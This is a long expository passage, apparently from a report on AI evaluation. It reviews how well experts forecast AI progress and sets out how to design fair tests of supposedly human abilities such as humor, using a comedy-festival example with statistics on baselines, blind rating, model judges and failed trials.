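To calculate a failure rate, we would need a list of claims written down before the outcome was known, each with a date and a test. Forecasts meet most of these conditions, although they aren't claims of uniqueness. A researcher who expects an AI to write a bestseller in 2049 believes that machines can write one, but the forecast also implies that it probably won't happen in the next few years. We can later check whether that was too pessimistic.

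### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of 352 researchers on when each of 32 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Each researcher considered only some of the tasks, so the forecast for bestselling fiction comes from 27 people.

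Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, judged which of the tasks an AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. These are nine of them:

| Task | Year by which researchers saw an even chance | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
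| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 2022 | No |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python code | 2024 | Yes |
| Write a high school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | No |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2026 | Yes |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | No |
| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | No |
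| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | No |

By Levermore's estimate, the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks by then, and he judged that AI had achieved ten. He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the researchers gave to task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times as soon.

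So the researchers were not, on the whole, too slow or too fast. But 0.21 is not an impressive score. A forecaster who gave every task the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would have done about as well. (No one could have known that share in advance, and Levermore's method rounded most forecasts down, which cost the researchers some accuracy.)

Although the errors balanced overall, text and code advanced faster than the researchers had forecast, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. Games may have lagged partly because labs lost interest. The researchers had given a 90% chance that an AI would master Angry Birds within six years, and Levermore thinks this hadn't happened mainly because no lab was seriously trying.

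The verdict on essays depended heavily on the judge. Levermore cited a teacher who had given two history essays by ChatGPT 9 out of 20 or less. After several readers disagreed, he accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot met the standard, but he considered it too recent for his count. If Bing is counted, AI reached the essay milestone about three years early.

### How the forecasts moved

In October 2023, AI Impacts, the organization behind the first survey, put similar questions to 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares their answers with those from a survey 14 months earlier, before ChatGPT. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. The researchers now saw at least an even chance that by 2028 an AI could produce a song that experienced listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a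 particular artist. According to AI Impacts, their date for bestselling fiction had moved to about 2030.

Bestselling fiction and hit songs are harder to check than the essay. In November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's chart of country music downloads, but a song needs far fewer buyers to lead that chart than to reach the Top 40. The disputed and disclosed AI novels described earlier don't settle whether AI can write a bestseller. Reaching the bestseller list also depends on marketing, so a good enough book could still miss it.

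The 2016 forecasts for mathematics look much too late. The researchers gave an even chance that an AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, by about 2050. By 2023, researchers expected this within ten years. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Putnam problems use more advanced mathematics, but another 25 years now seems far too long to allow for the difference.

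These dates are not very precise, because small changes in a question produced large changes in the answers. In the 2016 survey, one group estimated when AI would have an even chance of producing a Top 40 song, and their median answer was ten years. Another group estimated the chance of this happening within ten years, and their median answer was 27.5%. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2047, but not at every occupation until 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

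The 2023 survey also asked some researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last that machines could fully take over. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 mentions), ahead of health care practitioners and technicians (56) and the arts, entertainment and media (39). The researchers may have had a good reason to name their own field, such as believing that people would have to keep improving AI until it could do everything else. But people in other fields might also have chosen their own work.

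### Forecasters who kept score

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, scores the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of them concerned progress in AI, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

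| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Their low forecasts for AI therefore probably reflect something about AI or how people think about it, rather than pessimism about technology in general. The four results aren't independent evidence, though, because improvements in the same language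 models probably produced most of them.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Still, anyone who predicts a model's score will stop rising should explain why the trend would break.

A newer check, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, scored 421 people's forecasts of events in 2025 and found no consistent underestimate. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best model reached 40.7%. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on a test of fixing software bugs and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated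 how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

These forecasters did better on AI than those in the tournament, but they looked only about a year ahead. They were also an unusual group, since most found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who follow AI closely may have stopped underestimating its test scores, but the survey is little evidence that doctors or novelists have.

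It did include one question about persuasion. The forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its list of risks, so the question was never resolved. No other result in either check concerned empathy, humor, creative writing or persuasion.

One forecast that covers AI-written fiction is still open, but it will be hard to score. *Introducing LEAP* describes an expert panel that considered three scenarios for 2030. In the fastest, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. After a reader objected, it corrected the report to say that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later choose that scenario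 as the closest match to reality. Because the scenario combines novels with software engineering and cancer cures, the result won't show whether the experts were right about novels.

### When people expected too much

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known overoptimistic predictions about AI. In 1957 he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics considered valuable. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, published in 1965, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do", but by 1985 they were still far from it.

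Simon was right that a computer could become chess champion, but he got the timing wrong. Someone who said in 1957 that no computer ever would become champion would also have been wrong, but their prediction would have been more useful for the next three decades. Which error is worse depends on what people use the prediction for.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that within five years software would read scans better than radiologists could, though he said it might take ten. In 2025, US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. That year Hinton said he had been talking only about analyzing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

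The advice would have been risky even if the software had arrived on time. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. Hinton generalized from one task to a whole occupation, much as people do when they conclude from a few written replies that chatbots are more empathetic than doctors.

Simon and Hinton were wrong about future machines, but people can also credit an existing machine with abilities it lacks. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT introduced ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, it replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here?" Some users believed the program understood them, even after Weizenbaum explained how it worked. He wrote that brief exposure to it could cause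 "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The tendency to see understanding in a program's words is now called the ELIZA effect. It is the classic case of anthropomorphic bias, which is the opposite of anthropocentric bias and means crediting a machine with a human ability or feeling without adequate evidence. But Weizenbaum's evidence was mostly anecdotal, and not every user was fooled. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many people avoided questions that would confuse the program because they wanted to keep up the illusion. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later objected that he had mistaken people's need for somewhere to put their feelings for stupidity.

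ELIZA could make people feel understood even though it had no understanding, so high empathy ratings alone are poor evidence that a program understands. Current models can do far more than rephrase a sentence, and tests that ELIZA would fail can show this.

These cases don't give a failure rate either. People retell Simon's and Hinton's predictions because they were wrong, but rarely mention the researchers who in 2016 correctly expected an AI to win at poker by about 2020.

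### Which way the errors run

We can't tell which error was more common before 2016, because no one collected a fair sample of either. Simon expected too much too soon, while the people Turing was answering expected too little. The errors in the 2016 survey were roughly balanced overall. The 2022 tournament forecasts were clearly too low on AI, and the forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests. These results don't establish a clean trend, because different people answered different questions each time.

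Whether experts are too cautious or too optimistic seems to depend more on the type of claim than on the period. Since 2016, they have mostly been too cautious about what models can do with text, code and mathematics. They have been too optimistic about robots, at least up to 2023, and Hinton was too optimistic about replacing a whole occupation. One likely reason is that developers can collect text and test software cheaply, while a robot needs hardware that works in an untidy room.

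Most tests of empathy, humor, fiction and persuasion use text, and the experts have tended to predict that text abilities would arrive later than they did. A claim that no model will write a certain kind of text within five years is therefore suspect. Claims about what no machine will do in person have held up better so far, though there are very few examples.

Some claims have survived a direct test. The 2026 models in *StoryScope* wrote stories that were more alike than people's. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies more often chose to receive empathy from a person than from an AI, even though they rated the AI's replies higher. Both results could change with new models or new habits.

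Other claims still stand mainly because few researchers have tested them. The studies of empathy covered here didn't compare a machine with a nurse at a bedside, or a chatbot with a friend over several years. The persuasion experiments didn't compare a talking model with a skilled human speaker, and the tests of fiction didn't compare complete novels by people and current models. Slow progress in robotics is a slight reason to expect the claim about bedside care to last longer than the claims about writing, but a robot's performance at tasks like folding laundry is a poor guide to how well a machine could comfort someone who is dying.

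## How should a test of a supposedly human ability be designed?

A fair test starts from one precise claim and a written statement of what result would count against it. The evaluator then gives people and models comparable conditions and hides the source of each piece of work from the judges. The report should cover the whole range of scores, because a model can have the better average while people produce the best work. The procedure has eight steps:

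1. State which reading of the claim the test addresses.
2. Break the ability into parts.
3. Write down what result would count against the claim.
4. Choose the people to compare the model with.
5. Equalize time, length, information and incentives.
6. Hide the source of the work from the judges.
7. Include the people the work is meant for among the judges.
8. Report the whole distribution of scores.

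Suppose the director of a comedy festival says that no machine can write jokes as funny as people's, and an evaluator wants to test the claim.

### Settle the claim before collecting scores

The director's remark could mean any of the four claims that "uniquely human" covers, and blind ratings are evidence only about whether machines can write such jokes now or ever could. A testable version would be "No model available in December 2026 writes one-line jokes about the news that festival-goers find as funny as those of working comedians." The director should agree to the wording in advance. Otherwise, a good result for the model may start an argument about what the director meant.

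Evaluators are often vague about the ability they are testing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) from leading research conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. In 61% of the benchmarks, the ability had several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately.

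Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, did this for *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a prompt with a punch line. For the prompt "a taxi driver who has awakened", one answer was "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?" Four people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on overall funniness and five other qualities. The human answers were ones that had received the most, an average number, or the fewest votes on a comedy website. Here they are next to those of the best of three models:

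| Quality | Most-voted human answers | Average human answers | Least-voted human answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.63 | 2.32 | 2.14 | 2.28 |
| Clarity | 3.03 | 2.57 | 2.02 | 2.72 |
| Relevance | 3.05 | 2.65 | 2.26 | 2.83 |
| Intelligence | 2.04 | 1.73 | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| Empathy | 2.62 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 2.05 |
| Overall funniness | 2.56 | 1.91 | 1.23 | 1.80 |

Gemini's answers were clearer and more relevant than the average human answer but slightly less funny. Among the five component qualities, Gemini's answers trailed the best human answers most on empathy. A single funniness score would not have shown where the model fell short. Sakabe and colleagues defined empathy as how relatable an answer is, so their score does not measure empathy in the sense a doctor would mean.

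The evaluator should also decide in advance how to read the result. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people under four conditions, and 20 models, on the same questions about pictures. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen models beat the people in the first condition but only six beat those in the second, so someone who picked the condition after seeing the scores could have reported either number.

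For the jokes, the evaluator might decide that a gap of 0.2 points is too small to matter. The claim then fails if the whole 95% confidence interval for the model's average minus the comedians' average lies above −0.2. It survives if the whole interval lies below −0.2, and any other result is inconclusive. By this rule, the comparison between ChatGPT and *The Onion* was inconclusive, because its interval included −0.2. Many evaluators don't calculate an interval. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

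### Choose the people as carefully as the model

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner points out that researchers examine machines' scores skeptically but pay little attention to how they chose and scored the human participants. The published record supports this. About a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced tests of questions about images, and 52 reported no human baseline. About 28 more gave a human score without saying how many people produced it. Only one mentioned a time limit. A missing time limit would cause the same trouble in tests of humor or empathy, though these papers introduced neither.

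The right baseline depends on the claim, and the director's claim requires a comparison with working comedians. If the evaluator can also afford to test a group of ordinary people, the results will show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline, as they did in the persuasion experiments.

The evaluator must also decide how to combine people's answers. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests on which the best programs had beaten people at six. On one test, the human score was an average of individuals. On several others, it was the accuracy of a majority vote among five people. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

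$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{5-k} \approx 0.94$$

A program that scores 90% beats the average person and loses to the group, although the people and their answers are the same.

Declerck and colleagues found other mismatches. In almost all SuperGLUE tests, people answered only a sample of the questions the programs faced, as little as 3% in one case. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where researchers disclosed it, and low pay may have made people careless.

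Readers need enough detail about any human baseline to judge it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, calls for evaluators to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. An evaluator who includes no people has to explain why. Evaluators could report the same details when testing the ability to write jokes or condolence letters.

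### Give both sides a fair chance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, took his idea of fairness from research on infants and animals. Babies' poor control of their hands hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but when researchers show them puppet shows, they stare longer at objects that float than at objects that rest on something.

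A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. This made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples from image recognition:

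- Limit the machine as people are limited. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat, invisible to people, can make a program call it a dog. When researchers required the changes to work on programs that saw the picture through a simulated retina, the altered cat looked doglike to people too.
- Limit people as the machine is limited. Some programs label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". This seems bizarre until one learns that the program has to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
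- Give each a task that suits it. People can recognize an object from a small piece of a picture, but fail suddenly if the piece gets slightly smaller. Programs seemed to decline gradually instead, until researchers used pieces chosen for programs rather than for people. The programs then failed suddenly as well.

He doesn't expect every test to use all three, but he thinks an evaluator who reports a difference should consider whether unequal conditions could explain it.

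Evaluators running the festival test can start by giving the comedians and the model the same instructions. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, gave seven people per scenario the exact text of the model's prompt and changed only how they entered their answers. But identical instructions don't always create equal conditions, because a comedian already knows what a festival audience is like and a model may need the prompt to describe it.

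The way a question is asked can also favor humans or models. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank in which models often did worse at grammar when asked to pick the better of two sentences than when the researchers checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Asking the model to choose adds a task that is easy for people but has little to do with grammar.

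Whether a test should equalize conditions depends on the claim. If the claim is about the quality of the jokes, the comedians should get as much time as they normally take. The model's speed also matters if the festival wants to know who can supply 200 jokes by tonight. The persuasion experiments with debaters tested both a natural and an equalized condition. Running both costs about twice as much, but it lets evaluators separate quality from speed.

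Evaluators should also control for length, since judges may reward a longer piece for its thoroughness or just for its length. The simplest remedy is a word limit. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) required models to write stories of 200 to 500 words and vary the length, because models otherwise tend to write stories of nearly identical length. When the work already exists, the evaluator can compare pieces of similar length, as Ayers and colleagues did with doctors' replies. A smaller lead after this check doesn't prove that the judges merely rewarded length. A longer reply to a frightened patient may be better because it explains more, and matching on length removes that advantage too.

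People also need a reason to try. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) points out that in studies of people working with AI, the validity of the results depends on how participants behave, which incentives can change. Comedians could earn a fee for each joke plus a prize for the best-rated ones. The judges need an incentive too, or at least attention checks, such as the dummy scenarios in *GAIN* that told people which answer to select.

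### Hide the source and recruit the right judges

Blind rating, in which judges aren't told whether a person or an AI wrote each response, is the easiest safeguard. It matters because people tend to score the same words lower when they are told an AI wrote them. Judges can still guess the source, so the evaluator should ask them to name it after they finish rating. If they are usually right, the test wasn't blind even though the labels were hidden.

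A test of whether people value human work more needs authorship labels. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), judges compare texts with no labels, with true labels and with swapped labels, so the design can measure the effects of both the text and the label. The swapped condition shows whether a preference follows the text or the label. Because swapping the labels deceives the judges, the evaluator has to tell them the truth afterward.

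The judges should include festival-goers for the festival and patients for replies to patients, preferably the patients who asked the questions. Experts are useful for catching faults that an audience can't see, such as unsafe medical advice or a stolen joke. The evaluator should report the experts' and the audience's ratings separately, because an average would have hidden the disagreement between the two groups about the prompted models' fiction.

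### Why "who is funnier?" has two answers

Suppose the festival's judges rate the jokes, and the scores follow bell curves. The comedians' jokes average 2.4 with a spread (standard deviation) of 1.2. The model's jokes average 2.9 with a spread of only 0.6. These numbers are invented. Because the spreads differ, the standardized mean difference uses a combined one:

$$d = \frac{2.9 - 2.4}{\sqrt{(1.2^2 + 0.6^2)/2}} = \frac{0.5}{0.949} \approx 0.53$$

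The chance that a random joke by the model beats a random joke by a comedian is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.6^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.373) \approx 0.645$$

So the model wins about 64.5% of random pairs, and a headline might call it funnier than professional comedians. The picture changes when we count the jokes above a given score:

| Score | Comedians' jokes above it | Model's jokes above it |
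|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 63% | 93% |
| 3.0 | 31% | 43% |
| 3.4 | 20% | 20% |
| 4.0 | 9% | 3% |
| 4.5 | 4% | 0.4% |

The model rarely writes a terrible joke or a great one. Someone who needs one passable joke and will use whatever comes first is better off asking the model. The festival's director, who wants only jokes above 4.5, will find ten times as many among the comedians' jokes as among the model's. A few jokes are enough to reverse the result. The best of three scores about 3.4 on average for either side, and with more than three, the comedians' best scores higher. GPT-4o's memes showed a similar pattern.

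Even so, the director may not need comedians. About one in 25 of the comedians' jokes scores above 4.5, compared with one in 260 of the model's. Generating 260 jokes with the model costs almost nothing, but someone then has to find the good one.

Evaluators should therefore publish every score, or at least a chart of them, and say in advance which part of the distribution the claim is about. Testing a claim about the best work takes a much larger sample. With the invented numbers, about 57 jokes from each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in averages. For the same chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 0.4%, evaluators would need about 260 from each side.

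Noisy ratings can also distort the scores of the top jokes. Suppose individual judges' scores typically differ by 1 point from a joke's true quality. The average of two judges is then off by about $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$, which is more than the real spread of the model's jokes. Many of the model's top-scoring jokes would owe their rank to rating error. Twenty-five judges would reduce the error to 0.2, but it takes fewer ratings to have a few judges rate everything and then have new judges rate the top jokes from each side again.

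### Check for repetition and familiar material

To find out whether a model keeps writing nearly the same joke, the evaluator needs many answers to each prompt. A program can turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and then calculate a similarity $s_{ij}$ for each pair. For $n$ answers, the average similarity is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}$$

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes repetition within one model from similarity between models. A test should check for both, because a festival that gets jokes from three different models may still get the same idea three times.

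The average similarity of a model's answers means little without a human comparison. People given the same news story also come up with similar jokes, and *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) argues that a model's diversity score alone can't show how much repetition the model adds beyond this ordinary overlap. The evaluator should also rule out similarity that comes only from format, such as every answer being a numbered list. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett ruled this out on standard creativity tasks and still found the models' answers much more alike than people's.

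In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas as a group remained similar. An evaluator who improves the prompt until single jokes look original should therefore measure again how similar the jokes are to one another.

Another problem is that a model may have seen the test, or the joke, during training. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items secret and checking whether the others appear in common training data. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them. For the festival, prompts about that week's news would leave the model with fewer old jokes to repeat.

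The evaluator should also search all the answers, including the comedians' jokes, for copied text. Tutone and colleagues used a measure called the Creativity Index, which looks for sequences of at least five words that already exist in a huge collection of web text. It can help to catch plagiarism, but a high score doesn't mean that people will find a story creative, because its correlation with people's ratings of creativity was only 0.07.

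A test made for people may also miss the ways models fail. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, cite evidence that models do worse on tasks that are rare in their training text, and that small changes in wording or punctuation can alter their scores. Passing an exam is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. A test for a model should repeat questions in several wordings, which exams for people seldom do.

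Ibrahim and Cheng think that researchers rely too heavily on human comparisons. They used a program to find sentences in which a technology could plausibly be called "he" or "she" instead of "it". Among summaries of papers about language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. They want researchers to keep human tests and add tests designed for models. A claim that only humans have an ability compares humans with others, so testing it requires a human comparison.

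### When a model may serve as judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, and 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a model as a judge at least some of the time. A model judge is acceptable if its scores match those of the intended audience on a sample both have rated. The scores have to match on human work and AI work separately.

Tutone and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B failed this test as a judge. They collected people's blind ratings, on 11 qualities, of 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People gave the AI stories slightly higher averages on ten of the qualities, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Llama rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. It also gave every AI story the top score for creativity, so those scores couldn't distinguish good AI stories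 from bad ones. Its surprise scores for the human stories had almost no correlation with people's (0.01).

The study's human data was also weak. Each story received only about two ratings. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and a model had translated the human-written stories for those who read in Italian, so some may have been judging partly AI-written prose. But these weaknesses can't explain why the judge gave so many perfect scores.

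Researchers often describe this as self-preference, a tendency of models to favor their own writing. Llama had written none of the stories, however, so it seems to have preferred AI writing in general. Self-preference in the strict sense is also hard to prove, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, since a model might prefer its own work because it really is better. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by comparing judges:

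$$\Delta_{\text{self}} = \text{win rate given by a judge from the same family} - \text{average win rate given by the other judges}$$

If a model's work is better, the other judges should also rate it higher, and the result should be near zero. The Gemma judge favored its own family by 3.8 points, and the Llama judge favored its own by 2.6. The researchers used a majority vote of several judges to reduce such biases.

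A majority vote doesn't help when all the judges make the same mistake. Sakabe and colleagues mixed in answers that had been popular for different prompts. People rated these 0.68 out of 4 for funniness, while GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 2.41, 3.29 and 2.18. Any evaluator can run this check, and a judge that rates mismatched punch lines as funny isn't ready to judge jokes. The evaluator should also show each pair of jokes in both orders, because a model judge's choice can depend on the order.

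Models are better judges when there is something to check. Whether an explanation of a joke mentions the pun, for example, is closer to a matter of fact than whether the pun is funny. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a model scored explanations of jokes for accuracy and completeness. Its scores correlated with the main human evaluator's at 0.64 and 0.60, compared with 0.77 and 0.80 for two other people.

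People may disagree so much about what is funny that a model judge has hardly any standard to match. When Ajayi and Mitra tested their joke-writing model, three people all agreed on only 31.7% of 60 pairs of jokes, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. The model judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs, little better than a coin toss. In this situation, the evaluator needs more human judges and perhaps a narrower audience.

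Even an imperfect judge can save some money. The evaluator has the model rate all the jokes and people rate a random sample, then uses the sample to correct the model's average. At best, this reduces the number of human-rated jokes needed by the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. A correlation of 0.6 saves up to 36%. Sakabe and colleagues found correlations between 0.17 and 0.27 for funniness, which would save 7% at most, and that is hardly worth the trouble. (Their correlations might have been higher with more than four human ratings per answer.)

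### What to do with a small budget

The safeguards differ greatly in cost:

| Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|
| A precise claim and a written criterion | A few hours, and less freedom to reinterpret the result |
| Separate ratings for each part of the ability | More time per judge |
| A professional baseline | Fees, often the largest expense for short work |
| Natural and equalized conditions | About twice as many trials |
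| Blind rating | Almost nothing |
| Judges from the intended audience | Recruitment, and ethical review if they are patients |
| Enough items to compare the best work | Four or five times as many items |
| Checks for repetition and copying | Many answers per prompt, but little human time |
| A model judge | A sample of human ratings to test it against |

The share of the budget spent on judges depends on the length of the work. Suppose the festival test uses 60 jokes from each side and ten judges per joke, or 1,200 ratings. At 15 seconds each and $15 an hour, the ratings cost $75, while 60 professional jokes at $20 each cost $1,200. With 1,400-word stories, each rating takes about six minutes, and the same number of ratings costs $1,800. The prices are invented, but they show that replacing the human judges with a model would save too little to be worthwhile in a test of jokes.

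It is better to hire more writers than to ask each one for more jokes, because jokes by the same person tend to be similarly good or bad. If $m$ jokes come from each writer and their scores have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ jokes are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, six jokes from each of ten comedians are worth about 24 jokes by different people. The test would then say more about those ten comedians than about comedians in general.

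An evaluator with a small budget should still state the claim precisely, write down the criterion, have the work rated blind and publish every score, since these steps cost almost nothing. The remaining money should go first to a baseline that fits the claim and then to judges from the intended audience. Collecting more data can't fix a mismatch in either. A thousand jokes by amateurs won't show whether a model is as funny as a comedian, and ratings by computer science students won't show what a festival audience would laugh at, however many are collected.

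An evaluator running a small test can leave separate ratings for each part, swapped labels and a second set of conditions for a larger study. A small test can't show who writes the best jokes, and the evaluator should say so instead of naming a winner from the top three.

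## When can an evaluator say that a model cannot do something?

Failed tests alone rarely justify saying that a model cannot do something. They show only that a particular model, on a particular date and with a particular prompt, set of tools and number of attempts, did not do the task. The word "cannot" also covers prompts, tools and training that the evaluator never tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI's abilities, calls a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

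Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an appropriately narrow negative result from November 17, 2026. Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The result covers only those models and one organization's work, so it doesn't show that AI can't do such work.

### What sixty failures show

Suppose the comedy festival asks a model for 60 jokes and the judges reject every one. Let $p$ be the chance that any one joke is good enough, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

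$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 attempts it is 0.049, or about 5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.) The judges' results are therefore compatible with a model that writes a good joke one time in 20. Someone who asks such a model for 20 more jokes has a good chance of getting at least one that the judges would accept:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Ruling this out takes far more testing. The festival would need about 1,170 failures in a row to be 95% confident that 20 attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing at least one good joke.

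The same arithmetic applies when the evaluator hopes to see no harmful behavior. Sixty conversations without a harmful reply are compatible with an average rate of one harmful reply in twenty conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

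Attempts are often not independent. When ChatGPT was asked for a joke a thousand times, it mostly repeated the same 25, so 60 requests may produce far fewer than 60 different jokes. Suppose the festival asked for ten jokes on each of six topics, and the ten jokes on a topic always succeed or fail together. The festival then has only six independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 5% to 39%. The 20 later attempts may not be independent either. Someone who keeps repeating a prompt that doesn't work has less than a 64% chance of success, while someone who learns from each failure may have more.

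Extra trials don't help when one setting spoils every trial, because they only measure the spoiled score more precisely. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and varied only how much text a model could write before the test cut it off. With a limit of 192 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.0%. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased its score to 24.0%, and that of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 19.5% to 78.0%.

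Raising the limit also reversed a conclusion about training. At 192 tokens, fine-tuning seemed to raise the larger model's score from 1.0% to 14.0%. At 768 tokens, it lowered the score from 24.0% to 14.5%. The fine-tuned version already finished its answers within the short limit, so it gained almost nothing from the longer one.

Evaluators can miss mistakes like this until after publication. Nineteen days after releasing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original test.

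### How much elicitation changes the result

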